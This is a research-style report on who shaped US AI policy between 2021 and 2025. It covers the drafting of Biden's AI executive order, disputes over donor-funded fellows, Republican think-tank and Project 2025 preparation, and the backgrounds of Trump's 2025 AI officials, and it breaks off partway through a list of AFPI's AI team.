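The executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 gave federal agencies more than 100 tasks. It also required companies to tell the government about their most powerful models and largest computing clusters. Buchanan, by then special adviser for AI in the chief of staff's office, discussed the order at a December 2024 event recorded in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). He said the same people had written the order, the administration's earlier Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and its 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, though he gave most of the credit for the blueprint to Alondra Nelson and her OSTP team. His remarks place him close to the drafting of the order but do not identify any passage as his.

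Politico reported in December 2023 that Jeff Alstott and others at RAND had given the White House substantial written drafts for Biden's executive order on AI, especially for the section with the reporting requirements. Alstott had worked in the Biden White House alongside Matheny before joining RAND. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions, and RAND later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, pointed out in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) that the order contained all six recommendations from Alstott's Senate testimony that September. Alstott testified only six weeks before Biden signed the order, so the match could mean that the White House took RAND's advice, or that Alstott was recommending in public what he knew to be in the draft.

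### The argument over outside money

The first complaints concerned a different donor, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. In March 2022 Politico reported that a philanthropy of his had indirectly paid staff at OSTP. In *Playing Both Sides*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, Winters (2022) objected that Schmidt had heavy investments in AI companies. The concern was not limited to Republicans, though Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, later asked about Schmidt-funded fellows whom the Federation of American Scientists had placed in the administration.

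In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit whose co-founder Remco Zwetsloot had worked at CSET. Some critics worried about Moskovitz's financial interests, which included an early investment in the AI company Anthropic. Others, including the computer scientists Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, thought the fellows would draw Congress towards speculative catastrophes and away from problems such as bias and misinformation. Venkatasubramanian had co-written the administration's AI Bill of Rights blueprint.

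In July 2024, Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, demanded lists of borrowed staff from the Commerce Department, the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Transportation. In his letter to Commerce (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he noted that agencies said they had finished all the executive order's 180-day tasks after hiring only 150 people for AI work. He suspected that outsiders had done the rest of the work. He argued that large technology companies, by paying for such staff, were shaping AI policy from the inside in ways that would protect them from competitors.

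Parts of this argument are weak. Agencies could have given the work to existing employees, a possibility Cruz mentions. His press office wrote of agencies hiring "Big Tech AI employees" under the Act, but the Act does not allow companies to lend staff. The letter names two officials who had worked at leading AI companies, Paul Christiano and Tantum Collins, but does not show that either joined the government under the Act. In the best-documented case, Buchanan's, the government reimbursed Georgetown, so the available records indicate that taxpayers, rather than Moskovitz, paid for his work.

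Cruz was right about the secrecy, which the federal auditors had already found. A senator should not have to write to four agencies to learn who works there and who pays them.

The institutions replied that their donors did not direct them. CSET's spokesperson, Tessa Baker, told Politico that the centre had complete discretion over its research and recommendations. RAND said it had strict rules against influence by funders. Open Philanthropy denied having a financial motive, and Moskovitz promised to put any return on his Anthropic stake into philanthropy. In 2025 he transferred the stake, then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

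No published document contradicts him, and the Examiner concedes that ties to CSET do not prove that donors dictated anyone's views. It also notes that in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the chip export controls that Buchanan had helped design. But people at CSET were interested in the subject before Moskovitz invested in Anthropic. CSET lists a Brookings podcast on China's technology ambitions in which Khan and Zwetsloot took part in April 2020, roughly a year before his investment.

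A donor can influence policy without giving instructions, though, by paying for the careers of people who already agree with him. Open Philanthropy said in 2019 that it wanted policymakers to take accidents and arms races involving AI more seriously, and that it chose Matheny partly because he was "unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies". Horizon said that it did not screen fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk. Politico found a 2022 document saying that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks, but the document also welcomed ideological diversity. Conflict-of-interest law does not address this kind of selection, and it is hard to see how it could. Heritage's donors also paid for the careers of people they agreed with, but one foundation's preferences counted for more in AI because so few other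 institutions were training experts.

### Republican users

Republicans used the same network, mostly in Congress. The Republican senators Todd Young and Mike Rounds each had a Horizon fellow in 2023, working on biosecurity or AI. Senator Mitt Romney, also a Republican, said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Buchanan pointed out that Trump had also hired AI experts under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. In his December 2024 talk, he called the main aims of Biden's executive order and security memorandum "not particularly partisan ideas" and expected the incoming administration to keep much of them.

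After working at CSET, all four officials in the table got White House posts under a Democratic president. CSET says that policymakers across the political spectrum relied on its work, which is plausible for its research. Khan's career is the best evidence that a CSET expert could be useful to both parties. He is now a fellow at the Institute for Progress, a think tank. According to its biography of him, *Saif Khan*, he also served as a senior adviser to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which a Republican majority set up in 2023.

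## What did Republican-aligned groups prepare between 2021 and 2024?

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) opened on 13 April 2021, less than three months after Donald Trump left office. Brooke Rollins, who had run Trump's Domestic Policy Council, founded it with Linda McMahon, former head of the Small Business Administration, and Larry Kudlow, Trump's former chief economic adviser. Rollins became its president. AFPI started with 35 people and a first-year budget of $20 million, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2021). Two former Trump officials told Axios that it was by far the largest pro-Trump group apart from Trump's own operation in Florida.

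### An administration in waiting

AFPI hired people who had just lost their jobs. KION's *Ex-Trump aides form new policy group with $20 million initial budget* described its staff as former Trump aides, including cabinet secretaries and senior national security advisers. Bluey's *Trump Allies Join Forces to Fight for ‘America First’ Agenda* (2021) reported that Rick Perry, the former energy secretary, and John Ratcliffe, the former director of national intelligence, had joined by May. Rollins said that the institute would publish research papers and opinion pieces, hold events and make appearances at the state and federal levels. Bloomberg News' *Trump allies work to craft a platform going beyond fealty to him* (2021) presented this as an effort to turn Trump's chaotic way of governing into a policy platform.

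The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) is a 501(c)(3), the tax category for charities, so it may not take part in election campaigns. A sister organisation, America First Works, does the political work and presses for particular policies. AFPI's spending roughly doubled between 2021 and 2023, to $22.9 million, according to Ballotpedia's *America First Policy Institute*. Axios' *America First Policy Institute's "100-year plan" for Trumpism* later described the AFPI of these years as "something of an administration in waiting".

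A think tank job can preserve policy expertise, as it did for James Sherk. As a White House aide in 2019, he collected cases in which, as he saw it, career officials had obstructed Trump. He then wrote Schedule F, a plan to move as many as 50,000 career employees in policy-shaping jobs into a new category that would make them much easier to fire. Trump signed the order less than two weeks before the 2020 election, and Joe Biden repealed it. Sherk spent the following years at AFPI, where he could keep working on the subject. Few people know civil service law well enough to write such an order, and a law firm would have had little use for that knowledge.

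AFPI also ran a transition project, with much less publicity than Heritage's. In August 2024 Trump made McMahon, who chaired AFPI, a co-chair of his official transition team, so one of the people choosing among outside groups' candidates already knew AFPI's candidates well.

The Center for Renewing America was smaller and centered on its founder, Russell Vought, who had been Trump's budget director. Vought wrote the chapter on the president's executive office for Heritage's Project 2025. An anonymous online summary of it, *Chapter 2. Executive Office Of The Vice-President*, lists his main proposals, such as using the budget office's legal powers to control what agencies spend and putting loyal conservatives in charge of its divisions. In 2024 he was also policy director of the committee that wrote the Republican platform. The same few people often worked for several of these groups, so adding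 up the groups' staff and contributors would overstate how many experts the party had available.

### The four parts of Project 2025

Heritage and its partners launched Project 2025 in April 2022, and more than 50 conservative organisations had joined by 2023. Paul Dans, the project's director, wrote in Project 2025 (2023), an introductory note to the plan, that presidential candidates normally began planning their transitions in the late spring of election year or even after winning the nomination. He thought this was too late and wanted the next conservative president to have everything ready by noon on Inauguration Day.

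The project had four parts, which Dans called pillars:

- **The plan** was an 887-page edition of *Mandate for Leadership*, with 30 chapters covering the main federal agencies. Where conservatives disagreed, it set out the differences and left the choice to the president.
- **The personnel database** collected people willing to serve, along with recommendations from the coalition's members.
- **The training programme**, called the Presidential Administration Academy, taught newcomers online how government works. More experienced people could attend seminars in person.
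- **The playbook** was a set of transition plans that teams drafted for each agency, to put into effect as soon as the president was sworn in.

Heritage had been writing plans since 1980, but the personnel database was more unusual. Trump's supporters believed that his first administration had hired the wrong people. Few Republicans had expected him to win in 2016, so party veterans did much of the hiring. They brought in establishment figures and never filled some posts.

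Dans was a New York lawyer with no experience of government when he sent in his résumé after the 2016 election, and nobody replied. He got a job at the housing department in July 2019, and seven months later the White House sent him to the Office of Personnel Management. He came to think that many of his fellow appointees let career staff make the decisions because they knew too little about their agencies. This helps explain why Project 2025 trained potential appointees as well as listing them.

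In January 2023 about 15 people met at Heritage for three days to design the database, which Dans imagined as a "conservative LinkedIn". Officials would be able to search it for people suited to a particular job. ProPublica later described the sketches Dans showed the group, which used a fictional applicant called Betsy Ross. One page listed her occupation, the conservative group that had suggested her and the agencies considering her. Another showed reviewers' assessments of her application, her progress in training and any "red flags". A third showed the results of a search of her online record and her answers to a questionnaire about her ideology and policy beliefs.

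Project 2025's personnel database opened to applicants in May 2023. At the same time, John McEntee, who had run the White House personnel office at the end of Trump's first term, joined as an adviser. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Former PPO Director John McEntee Joins Project 2025; Personnel Database Launches* (2023), applicants filled in a profile and uploaded a résumé. Coalition members then reviewed the applicants, matched them to agencies and prepared suggestions for an eventual transition team, though Heritage had no power to appoint anyone.

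Someone at the January meeting told ProPublica that the database would cost more than $2 million. By July 2024 it held more than 10,000 names, at roughly $200 each. That was about two and a half candidates for each of the roughly 4,000 political posts. Dans also wanted to use it to find candidates for career jobs that Schedule F might open up. If a new president had replaced all 50,000 affected employees, the database would have had enough names for only about one job in five, though Sherk told ProPublica that the idea of firing that many was "just insane".

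Keeping someone's name in a database costs little because another employer pays their salary, but for the same reason it does little to keep their expertise up to date. AFPI paid a few dozen people to work on policy full time, while most of the people on Heritage's list presumably continued in their existing work. A database may be good enough for finding a press secretary or a confidential assistant, but it is much less useful for finding someone who is supposed to know what the latest AI models can do.

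The vetting also concentrated on loyalty. Nothing in ProPublica's description of the sketches suggests that candidates were tested on technical knowledge, although a résumé would give some idea of it. A transition team that needed someone to assess whether a model could help make a biological weapon would have learned a lot about each candidate's politics but would have had to check their technical knowledge itself.

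### The campaign's disavowal

*Mandate for Leadership* was meant to attract attention, but in 2024 it attracted too much. Biden and then Kamala Harris made Project 2025 the centrepiece of their case against Trump, citing proposals such as stricter rules on an abortion pill and abolishing some federal agencies. Trump publicly disavowed it. At the end of July Dans resigned, and Trump's campaign managers, Susie Wiles and Chris LaCivita, said they would greatly welcome reports of the project's demise. They warned that things would "not end well" for anyone who exaggerated their own influence with Trump.

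The disavowal is hard to take entirely at face value. Trump had acknowledged in a 2022 speech that Heritage would write a detailed plan for the movement, and many of the people involved had worked for him (Muenster, *Project 2025*, Brookings commentary, 2024). His own campaign programme, Agenda47, also overlapped substantially with the book. The campaign had good reason to distance itself from an unpopular document, whatever it meant to do with the proposals. *Trump, Project 2025 and the Dismantling of the Administrative State* (2025) reported one count in which about half of the proposals were complete or under way by September 2025. But Trump had campaigned on many of them himself, so, as with Reagan and the 1980 edition, the figure cannot show how much the book influenced him.

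By the time Dans resigned, the work was largely finished. The database and training seminars already existed, and he told Heritage's staff that the project had always been due to wind down around the party conventions. But the episode shows a risk of preparing in public, since a plan that attracts recruits and donors can also give opponents campaign material and make the people who wrote it embarrassing to appoint. AFPI published less about its transition work and had no comparable trouble.

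### AI in the 887 pages

*Mandate for Leadership* discusses AI only briefly, mainly as a competition China might win, and otherwise as a research priority or a tool for government agencies.

The most direct proposal is a paragraph of just over 100 words in *Federal Communications Commission* by Brendan Carr, a Republican member of that commission. Carr argued that American businesses were helping China to become the world leader in AI, often unwittingly, by improving the datasets of companies beholden to the Communist Party. One way was by selling access to powerful cloud computing. He called for a comprehensive plan to stop American companies contributing to China's AI goals, directly or indirectly, but did not say what should be in it. He had found a real gap, because a Chinese company that rents computing time doesn't need to import any chips. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed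 making cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained large AI models. Its rule on remote access followed in 2026.

Carr was a member of the commission when he wrote this, not a think tank employee. By law no more than three of the commission's five members can belong to the same party, and by tradition the president lets the other party's Senate leader choose the minority members. An out-of-power party can therefore keep a few communications experts inside the government, with official salaries and staff. The four offices that matter most for AI risk have no such seats.

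The chapter with the most practical importance for AI hardly discusses AI at all. Gilman, in *Department of Commerce*, mentioned it as one of several fields in which China had made dramatic leaps with the help of American technology, and also suggested using it to detect companies that evade trade duties. But he gave about four pages to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls chip exports, and his proposals were much more specific than Carr's:

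- **Foreign products with American parts.** A product made abroad can need an American export licence if enough of it consists of controlled American content. Thomas Gilman proposed lowering the threshold from 25% to 10%, and to zero for critical technologies.
- **Foreign products made with American technology.** He wanted to broaden the rules that extend American controls to these goods. Biden's October 2022 controls already used such a rule to reach advanced chips made outside the United States.
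- **Disputes between departments.** Commerce could overrule the Defense, State and Energy departments on a licence. Gilman wanted each department to have an equal vote, with unresolved cases going up to the national security adviser and the four secretaries. He complained that the bureau denied only 1.2% of licences.
- **Inspections.** The bureau would have to refuse licences for any country, such as China or Russia, that did not let American officials check properly how buyers were using the goods.

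He also wrote that if the United States was already in a cold war with China, it should ban or control nearly all exports there unless there was a good reason to allow them, such as humanitarian aid.

These proposals favor tighter export controls, as did the work of Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan under Biden. Chhabra had pushed Commerce to restrict more than it wanted to, and Gilman's voting rule would have made that easier for anyone who tried it later. Two of the people the book credits for the Commerce chapter, James Rockas and Robert Burkett, later became deputy under secretary and chief of staff at the bureau, according to the National Law Review. So Republicans had a detailed plan for chip exports, at least, and some people who knew what was in it.

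The groups prepared much less on testing AI models. Gilman raised the possibility of merging NIST, the standards institute, with the patent office, and eliminating or moving any research not essential to its mission. He can't have been aiming at NIST's AI testing centre, because Biden's administration didn't set it up until later in 2023. He also thought drastic changes to the department were unlikely, and based most of his chapter on its existing structure.

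Vought's chapter of Project 2025's *Mandate for Leadership* deals with AI even more briefly. During Trump's first term, AI was one of five "Industries of the Future" given priority in federal research funding, and the list grew to thirteen under Biden. The chapter recommends that OSTP, the White House science office, review and narrow the list, with the next administration deciding which fields to keep. Its discussion of OSTP gives more space to the federal climate research programme, which Vought wanted to rein in.

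Elsewhere in the book, the contributors mostly saw AI as a tool for agencies. Muenster reports that they suggested using it to detect Medicare fraud and foreign interference on social media, and Futurism reports that they also suggested it for making better use of intelligence data. Muenster judged the AI policy "neither clear nor comprehensive". She found no mention of OpenAI or its competitors, and no solutions on safety or privacy.

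Timing partly explains this. Heritage published the book in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, so much of it must have been written before most people in Washington had thought seriously about AI. According to the Heritage Foundation, this was the earliest *Mandate* ever published, months before the first Republican primary debate. The early start gave Heritage more time to recruit and train people. But the plan was nearly two years old when Trump took office, and a good deal had happened in AI by then, so what it said about AI had aged much worse than a proposal about the patent office would have.

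### The technology think tanks

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), which has roots in Silicon Valley, was better placed to keep up. It began there in 2014 as Lincoln Labs, later became the Lincoln Network, and took its present name when it was refounded in 2023. It is now a national technology think tank with headquarters near the Capitol. It lists five focus areas: frontier AI (the most advanced models), energy and infrastructure, science and innovation, technology and statecraft, and "governance futurism".

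FAI tries to help technologists and policymakers understand each other. It organises events in technology hubs around the country, writes papers, builds software tools and runs programmes to train future officials. Like AFPI, it is a charity with a separate organisation for lobbying. Its supporters have included long-established conservative foundations, several AI companies and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the foundation that started CSET.

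FAI also differs from Heritage in letting its staff contradict each other in public, provided that their positions are consistent with its mission. FAI itself generally takes no position, so it has no equivalent of *Mandate for Leadership* for a president to carry out. But the policy made FAI a possible home for a conservative who worried about dangerous AI while much of the party was mainly worried about regulation, because FAI didn't have to settle that argument first, as an organisation with a single agreed programme would have.

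FAI did employ at least one such person, the economist Samuel Hammond. In May 2023 he called in Politico Magazine for a "Manhattan Project for AI safety", a large government effort that would bring the leading AI companies together to work on the dangers. Dean Ball, who was sceptical of much proposed AI regulation, worked at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. In October 2024 he and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who feared a catastrophe, proposed in Time that AI companies disclose more about their most advanced systems.

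In Congress, where a party out of power still has staff, other Republicans worked on severe risks from AI. In April 2024 the Republican senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran joined Jack Reed, a Democrat, and Angus King, an independent, in proposing federal oversight of the most powerful models to guard against biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. Working on the proposal required someone in each senator's office to learn the subject.

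We can't reliably count Republican experts on severe AI risk from these examples. FAI lists frontier AI as a subject without naming the people who work on it, and congressional staff rarely publish under their own names. Many analysts also wrote about AI in general, and whether to count someone who spent most of the year on chips or energy and a month on model testing is a matter of judgment. However, if the AI testing centre's budget pays for about forty people, most of them career staff, even ten well-prepared Republicans would have made a real difference to how an incoming administration ran it. It is unclear whether Project 2025's 10,000 names included ten such people, or any.

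### The draft order of July 2024

By the summer of 2024 some of Trump's allies had a more up-to-date AI plan. The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* (2024) described a draft executive order with a section called "Make America First in AI". The order would have:

- started a series of "Manhattan Projects" to develop military technology;
- begun an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations";
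- created "industry-led" agencies to evaluate AI models and protect AI systems from foreign adversaries.

Hammond had wanted a Manhattan Project to make AI safer, whereas the draft used the name for building weapons and other military systems. But the draft also covered model testing and security, which are part of AI risk expertise. It differed from Biden's approach mainly in who would do the work. Biden's order used emergency powers to require safety testing of the next generation of AI systems. If industry led the testing, the government would need fewer experts of its own, and a party that planned to govern this way would have less reason to train them, though it would still need someone who could judge the quality of the companies' tests.

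One person told The Washington Post anonymously that AFPI employees had been involved in the effort. AFPI spokeswoman Hilton Beckham said that the document did not represent the institute's "official position", that it was one of thousands of policy ideas the institute received each month, and that the institute did not coordinate with any candidate or campaign. The Trump campaign responded with a link to a 2023 blog post, which said that no policy announcement was official unless it came from Trump or an authorised member of his campaign.

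The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Employees can help write something their employer never adopts, and the tax status of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) gave it a strong reason to deny working with a campaign, whoever had drafted the order. Beckham's suggestion that the document was just one of the ideas people sent in still fits poorly with the anonymous account. The section title is weak evidence of AFPI's involvement, because "America First" was also Trump's slogan. AFPI's own published programme, *America First AI Agenda*, cites research from 2025, so it came out too late to help with the campaign or the transition.

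The Washington Post also reported that Heritage was drafting new AI policies as part of Project 2025. The project therefore continued to work on AI after its 2023 book, and anyone who judges the coalition's AI work by that book alone will probably underestimate it.

The Republican platform, adopted that same month, has two sentences on AI. In the first, the party promises to repeal Biden's executive order, on the grounds that it hinders innovation and imposes "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. In the second, it supports "AI Development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". Neither sentence covers what should happen to the order's requirement that companies tell the government about their most powerful models, or who should test those models. The platform would have given an official who arrived in January 2025 little guidance beyond repealing the order.

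Support from the technology industry was also growing. In July Elon Musk and the investor Bill Ackman endorsed Trump, and the party gave a convention speaking slot to David Sacks, a former PayPal executive who had held a fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco home. Sacks co-hosted the *All-In* podcast, on which Trump had recently appeared. After that interview another host, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, said that people were "coming out of the woodwork" to support Trump, and that he could change things if he built a cabinet from those who were "extremely technical, thoughtful". The Washington Post noted that more military spending on AI would probably benefit companies such as Palantir, Anduril and Scale, whose executives had close ties to the party. These people had their own companies and investment funds, and had never needed a think tank to support them while Republicans were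 out of power.

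## Where did Trump's 2025 AI officials come from?

Few of the people who ran AI policy at the start of Donald Trump's second term had spent the Biden years working at a think tank. Most had been at technology companies, investment firms, law firms or universities. The groups that prepared for Trump's return supplied many officials, but nearly all of them went to other parts of the government.

### A fast start that didn't last

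The effect of the preparation is clearest in the first quarter of 2025, when Trump sent the Senate 289 nominations. Brookings found that this was more than four times the average for presidents from Ronald Reagan to Joe Biden, and more than six times Trump's first-term figure. He made 163 personnel announcements during the transition, 33 more than Barack Obama had made, and 66 nominations on Inauguration Day, 30 more than the previous record, set by Biden.

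The pace of nominations fell in every quarter after March. Trump made only 165 more that year, while his predecessors averaged 424 over the same nine months. He finished the year with 454, fewer than most recent presidents, and withdrew 54 of them. The pattern would make sense if outside groups had supplied a stock of vetted candidates and the White House had then used it up. But Trump also changed his personnel director during the year, and replacing failed nominees must have taken much of the personnel office's time.

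By September 2025, Trump had sent the Senate far more nominees than at the same point in 2017, but it had confirmed only about the same number. The Republican majority then changed the rules so that it could approve any number of nominees below Cabinet level in a single vote. Three large groups approved this way made up more than 60% of the year's 352 confirmations. For most Senate-confirmed jobs, the rule change probably affected when people could start work more than the outside groups' preparation did. Many of the AI staff avoided the delay because they were White House advisers, who don't need confirmation.

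Senior White House staff also left at a lower rate in 2025 (just under 30%) than in 2017 (a little over a third), though both rates were far above those of earlier presidents. Brookings partly credits AFPI, the Center for Renewing America and Heritage, whose preference for loyal candidates may have reduced infighting. But all the senior staff forced to resign in 2025 worked at the National Security Council, one of the four offices that matter most for AI risk.

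### Counting AFPI and Project 2025 alumni

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) appears to have placed more people than any other group. By its own count, more than 96 of its alumni had entered the executive branch by early 2026, and six of its leaders had joined the Cabinet. That is a little over 2% of all political posts, and AFPI began with 35 staff. The Heritage Foundation, which is much older and larger, had 36 alumni in ProPublica's database for Trump's first term.

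AFPI had also paid some of these people well. ABC News' *How Trump's 'cabinet in waiting' has lived up to its reputation* (2025) counted nearly $2.6 million in AFPI payments to incoming officials, based on the financial disclosures available just before the inauguration. Brooke Rollins, who became agriculture secretary, earned more than $1 million from AFPI in 2024. Pam Bondi, Trump's choice for attorney general, reported $520,000. At those rates, a think tank can compete with a law firm, at least for its best-known people.

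Outside counts are lower. *Mapping the Authoritarian Movement*, by the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism, a campaign group hostile to AFPI, identified 27 former AFPI people in the administration, 17 contributors to Project 2025's policy book and eight people from Heritage. It acknowledges that these figures are probably too low, because it looked only at organisations' leaders and board members. AFPI has reason to make its influence look large to impress donors, and so do its critics, who want to alarm their own donors.

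The number of Trump's picks tied to Project 2025 depends mostly on how close a connection is required. Axios' *Top Trump picks have ties to Project 2025* (2024) found at least 18 who were authors or contributors. American Bridge's *ICYMI* (2025), from a Democratic political committee, cited a Newsweek count of at least 31 that also included the project's instructors and the founders of its partner organisations. DeSmog's *MAPPED* (2025) found more than 50 by including anyone with links to the groups behind the project. The project had so many partners that it would be hard to staff a Republican administration without hiring people linked to some of them.

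Some people on the lists were not policy experts, as was also true of Heritage's alumni in the first term. AFPI's chief events officer became a deputy chief of staff at the Education Department, and its director of fundraising operations became director of Cabinet affairs. At least six former AFPI staff took senior posts at the Education Department, which AFPI had studied closely and McMahon now ran. The Global Project names others at the Treasury, the CIA and several other agencies, but nobody at OSTP or the Commerce Department.

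Kevin Hassett was the AFPI alumnus with the most obvious connection to AI policy. He had chaired AFPI's board of academic advisers and became head of the National Economic Council, the White House office that coordinates economic policy. Hassett, an economist, had held a senior White House post in Trump's first term, so he had little need for AFPI to bring him to Trump's attention.

### The leaked questionnaires

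In June 2025, Distributed Denial of Secrets, a non-profit that publishes leaked data, released more than 13,000 responses to Project 2025's questionnaire for job applicants. These should be the best evidence of whether the personnel database worked, because researchers can compare the applicants' names with lists of officials.

The Bulwark's *The Trump Admin Appointees Who Love Buchanan and Bukele* matched responses to officials at the Department of Homeland Security, the Education Department and the Office of Personnel Management, in several cases using personal details from an unredacted copy. Many of the responses praised foreign strongmen or attacked civil rights law.

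None of the officials confirmed filling in the form. Three self-described liberals told the reporter that they had applied, either to clog up the process or to monitor it. One conservative in the file couldn't remember applying and said the answers didn't sound like him. The file is therefore good evidence of what Project 2025 asked and what applicants thought it wanted to hear, but weaker evidence of what any particular official believes.

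A match also doesn't show that the database got someone a job. Craig Trainor, who became the Education Department's acting civil rights chief, appears in the file, but he had also worked for AFPI and for a Republican congressman. Noah Peters had been under consideration for the Labor Department two years earlier, as part of Project 2025, but ended up at the Office of Personnel Management. The database may still have helped him get into government, or he might have been hired anyway. None of the officials The Bulwark names worked on AI.

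### The people who ran AI policy

The AI officials had mostly come by other routes. This table covers eight of the most senior people who worked on AI in 2025.

| Official | Post in 2025 | Work in 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Kratsios | Director of OSTP | Managing director at Scale AI; on FAI's board from 2023 |
| David Sacks | White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency | Investor at Craft Ventures, his own fund |
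| Sriram Krishnan | Senior White House policy adviser on AI | Partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz |
| Lynne Parker | Principal deputy director of OSTP | White House AI official until 2022, then the University of Tennessee |
| Dean Ball | Senior policy adviser on AI at OSTP | Hoover Institution, then the Mercatus Center; briefly at FAI before joining OSTP |
| Jeffrey Kessler | Head of the Bureau of Industry and Security | Partner at the law firm WilmerHale |
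| David Feith | Senior director for technology at the National Security Council | Adjunct senior fellow at CNAS |
| Emil Michael | The Pentagon's research chief | Technology investor |

Kratsios, Parker, Kessler and Feith had all served in Trump's first administration. After it ended, Kratsios went to a company, Parker eventually to a university, Kessler to a law firm and Feith to CNAS, the think tank that had supplied many officials to the Obama administration. Feith was the only returning official in the table who had been at a think tank. Trump fired him in April 2025, after less than three months in the job, during the purge of the National Security Council.

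Kratsios is the most important case, because he ran the office that coordinated the administration's AI plan. He had been the government's chief technology officer from 2019 and then also the Pentagon's acting research chief. In a questionnaire for the Senate Commerce Committee, he listed four years at Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models and tests the trained models. He also listed a Stanford fellowship from 2024. He published three articles after leaving office, all about threats from China and none mainly about AI.

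Kratsios also kept up his contacts by giving about ten talks on AI in 2023 and 2024 and testifying to a House subcommittee in October 2023 about managing AI's risks. He had spoken at a conference run by FAI's predecessor, the Lincoln Network, in 2018, five years before he joined FAI's board, so the seat probably reflected a reputation and a relationship that he already had. As a former chief technology officer whose employer was testing the latest models, he was an obvious candidate to run OSTP, whether or not he sat on FAI's board.

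Parker, a computer scientist, had directed the National AI Initiative Office, which Kratsios helped set up at OSTP near the end of the first term. Unusually, she stayed on under Biden for about a year and a half. Her career shows that the party out of power can also keep some of its experts in government, if the new president considers their work technical enough to leave them in place.

Sacks got his position in a different way. He had raised money for Trump and was close to JD Vance, the incoming vice president, according to Fortune's *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* (2024). GZERO Media's *Meet David Sacks, the new White House AI czar* noted that he took the job part-time and stayed at his fund. The law limits such "special government employees" to 130 days of work a year, or about two and a half days a week. This arrangement let an investor like Sacks keep his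 business while working on government policy, though it would suit few people at a think tank.

Krishnan had worked at Facebook and Twitter before becoming an investor, and had helped Elon Musk after Musk bought Twitter. His appointment caused a row among Trump's supporters because he favoured skilled immigration, according to *Senior AI Advisor to Leave Trump Administration* (Brady, 2026). That view might well have counted against him on a questionnaire like Project 2025's.

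Ball is the only person in the table who worked at think tanks throughout the four years. He worked on state and local government at Hoover, then moved to Mercatus in 2024 and wrote about AI there and in his newsletter, *Hyperdimensional*. He had never held a government job, so like Saif Khan at CSET, he was a newcomer to government rather than a displaced official.

Eight people is a small group, and junior staff, who rarely appear in the press, may have come from different places.

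### From the draft order to the AI Action Plan

A think tank can also influence policy through its drafts, even if none of its staff join the government. Rollins said in April 2024 that AFPI had 298 executive orders ready for the next president. AFPI kept most of its transition work private, so outsiders can't tell how many of the orders dealt with AI. The best available test of whether its drafts influenced AI policy is the draft AI order that The Washington Post described in July 2024, which AFPI employees reportedly helped with.

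Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office, as Republicans had promised in their platform. Three days later he signed his own order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It was short and mostly assigned tasks to others. Agencies had to review everything they had done under Biden's order and suspend or change whatever conflicted with the new policy. Kratsios, Sacks and the national security adviser had 180 days to produce an action plan.

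OSTP asked the public for ideas for *America's AI Action Plan* and received more than 10,000 comments, including some from think tanks. Ball joined the office in April and became the plan's main staff drafter. Constantin (2026) writes in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* that Krishnan also played a central part. The White House published the plan, which had more than 90 recommended actions, on 23 July 2025. Ball left the government the next month.

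| Draft order, July 2024 | Trump's order, January 2025 | AI Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| "Manhattan Projects" for military technology | Nothing | Many steps to speed up the Pentagon's use of AI, but no Manhattan Project |
| Immediate review of burdensome regulations | Review of actions taken under Biden's order | Wider search for federal rules that hinder AI; pressure on states with strict AI laws |
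| Industry-led agencies to evaluate models | Nothing | The government's own testing centre to evaluate advanced models, working with companies |
| Industry-led agencies to protect AI from foreign adversaries | Nothing | Government help for companies against spying and hacking; security standards for military data centres |

Only the review of regulations appears in all three documents. It is also the item that any Republican administration would have been most likely to propose on its own, since the party had already complained in its platform that Biden's policies held back innovation. The Manhattan Project comparison reappeared in November 2025, in an order launching the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to speed up scientific research with AI. The comparison was common in AI policy by then, so its reappearance is weak evidence about who had read the draft.

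On model testing, the item most relevant to AI risk, the administration did almost the opposite of what the draft had proposed. It kept the testing centre that Biden had created and gave it the job of checking advanced models for national security risks. The plan also directed agencies to recruit leading AI researchers so that the government could continue this work.

Project 2025 had made more detailed proposals on chips, and at least two people credited in its Commerce chapter took senior jobs at the Bureau of Industry and Security. The Action Plan supported tighter controls on some chipmaking equipment, broadly in line with that chapter. But in December 2025 Trump departed from the chapter's approach, saying he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, which are more powerful than anything it could previously sell to China, to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% cut.

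Overall scores for Project 2025 don't show cases like this one. Heritage said in a message that the administration had acted on 283 of the project's 532 recommendations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Over Half of Project 2025 Now in Place, Heritage Foundation Says*. AFPI reported a figure of nearly 91% for its own agenda, counting policies the administration had "advanced" as well as those it had implemented.

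### AFPI's late start on AI

AFPI announced a dedicated AI team on 15 October 2025, four and a half years after it opened and almost nine months after Trump returned to office. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team* (2025) named four people:

- Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, who chairs it;
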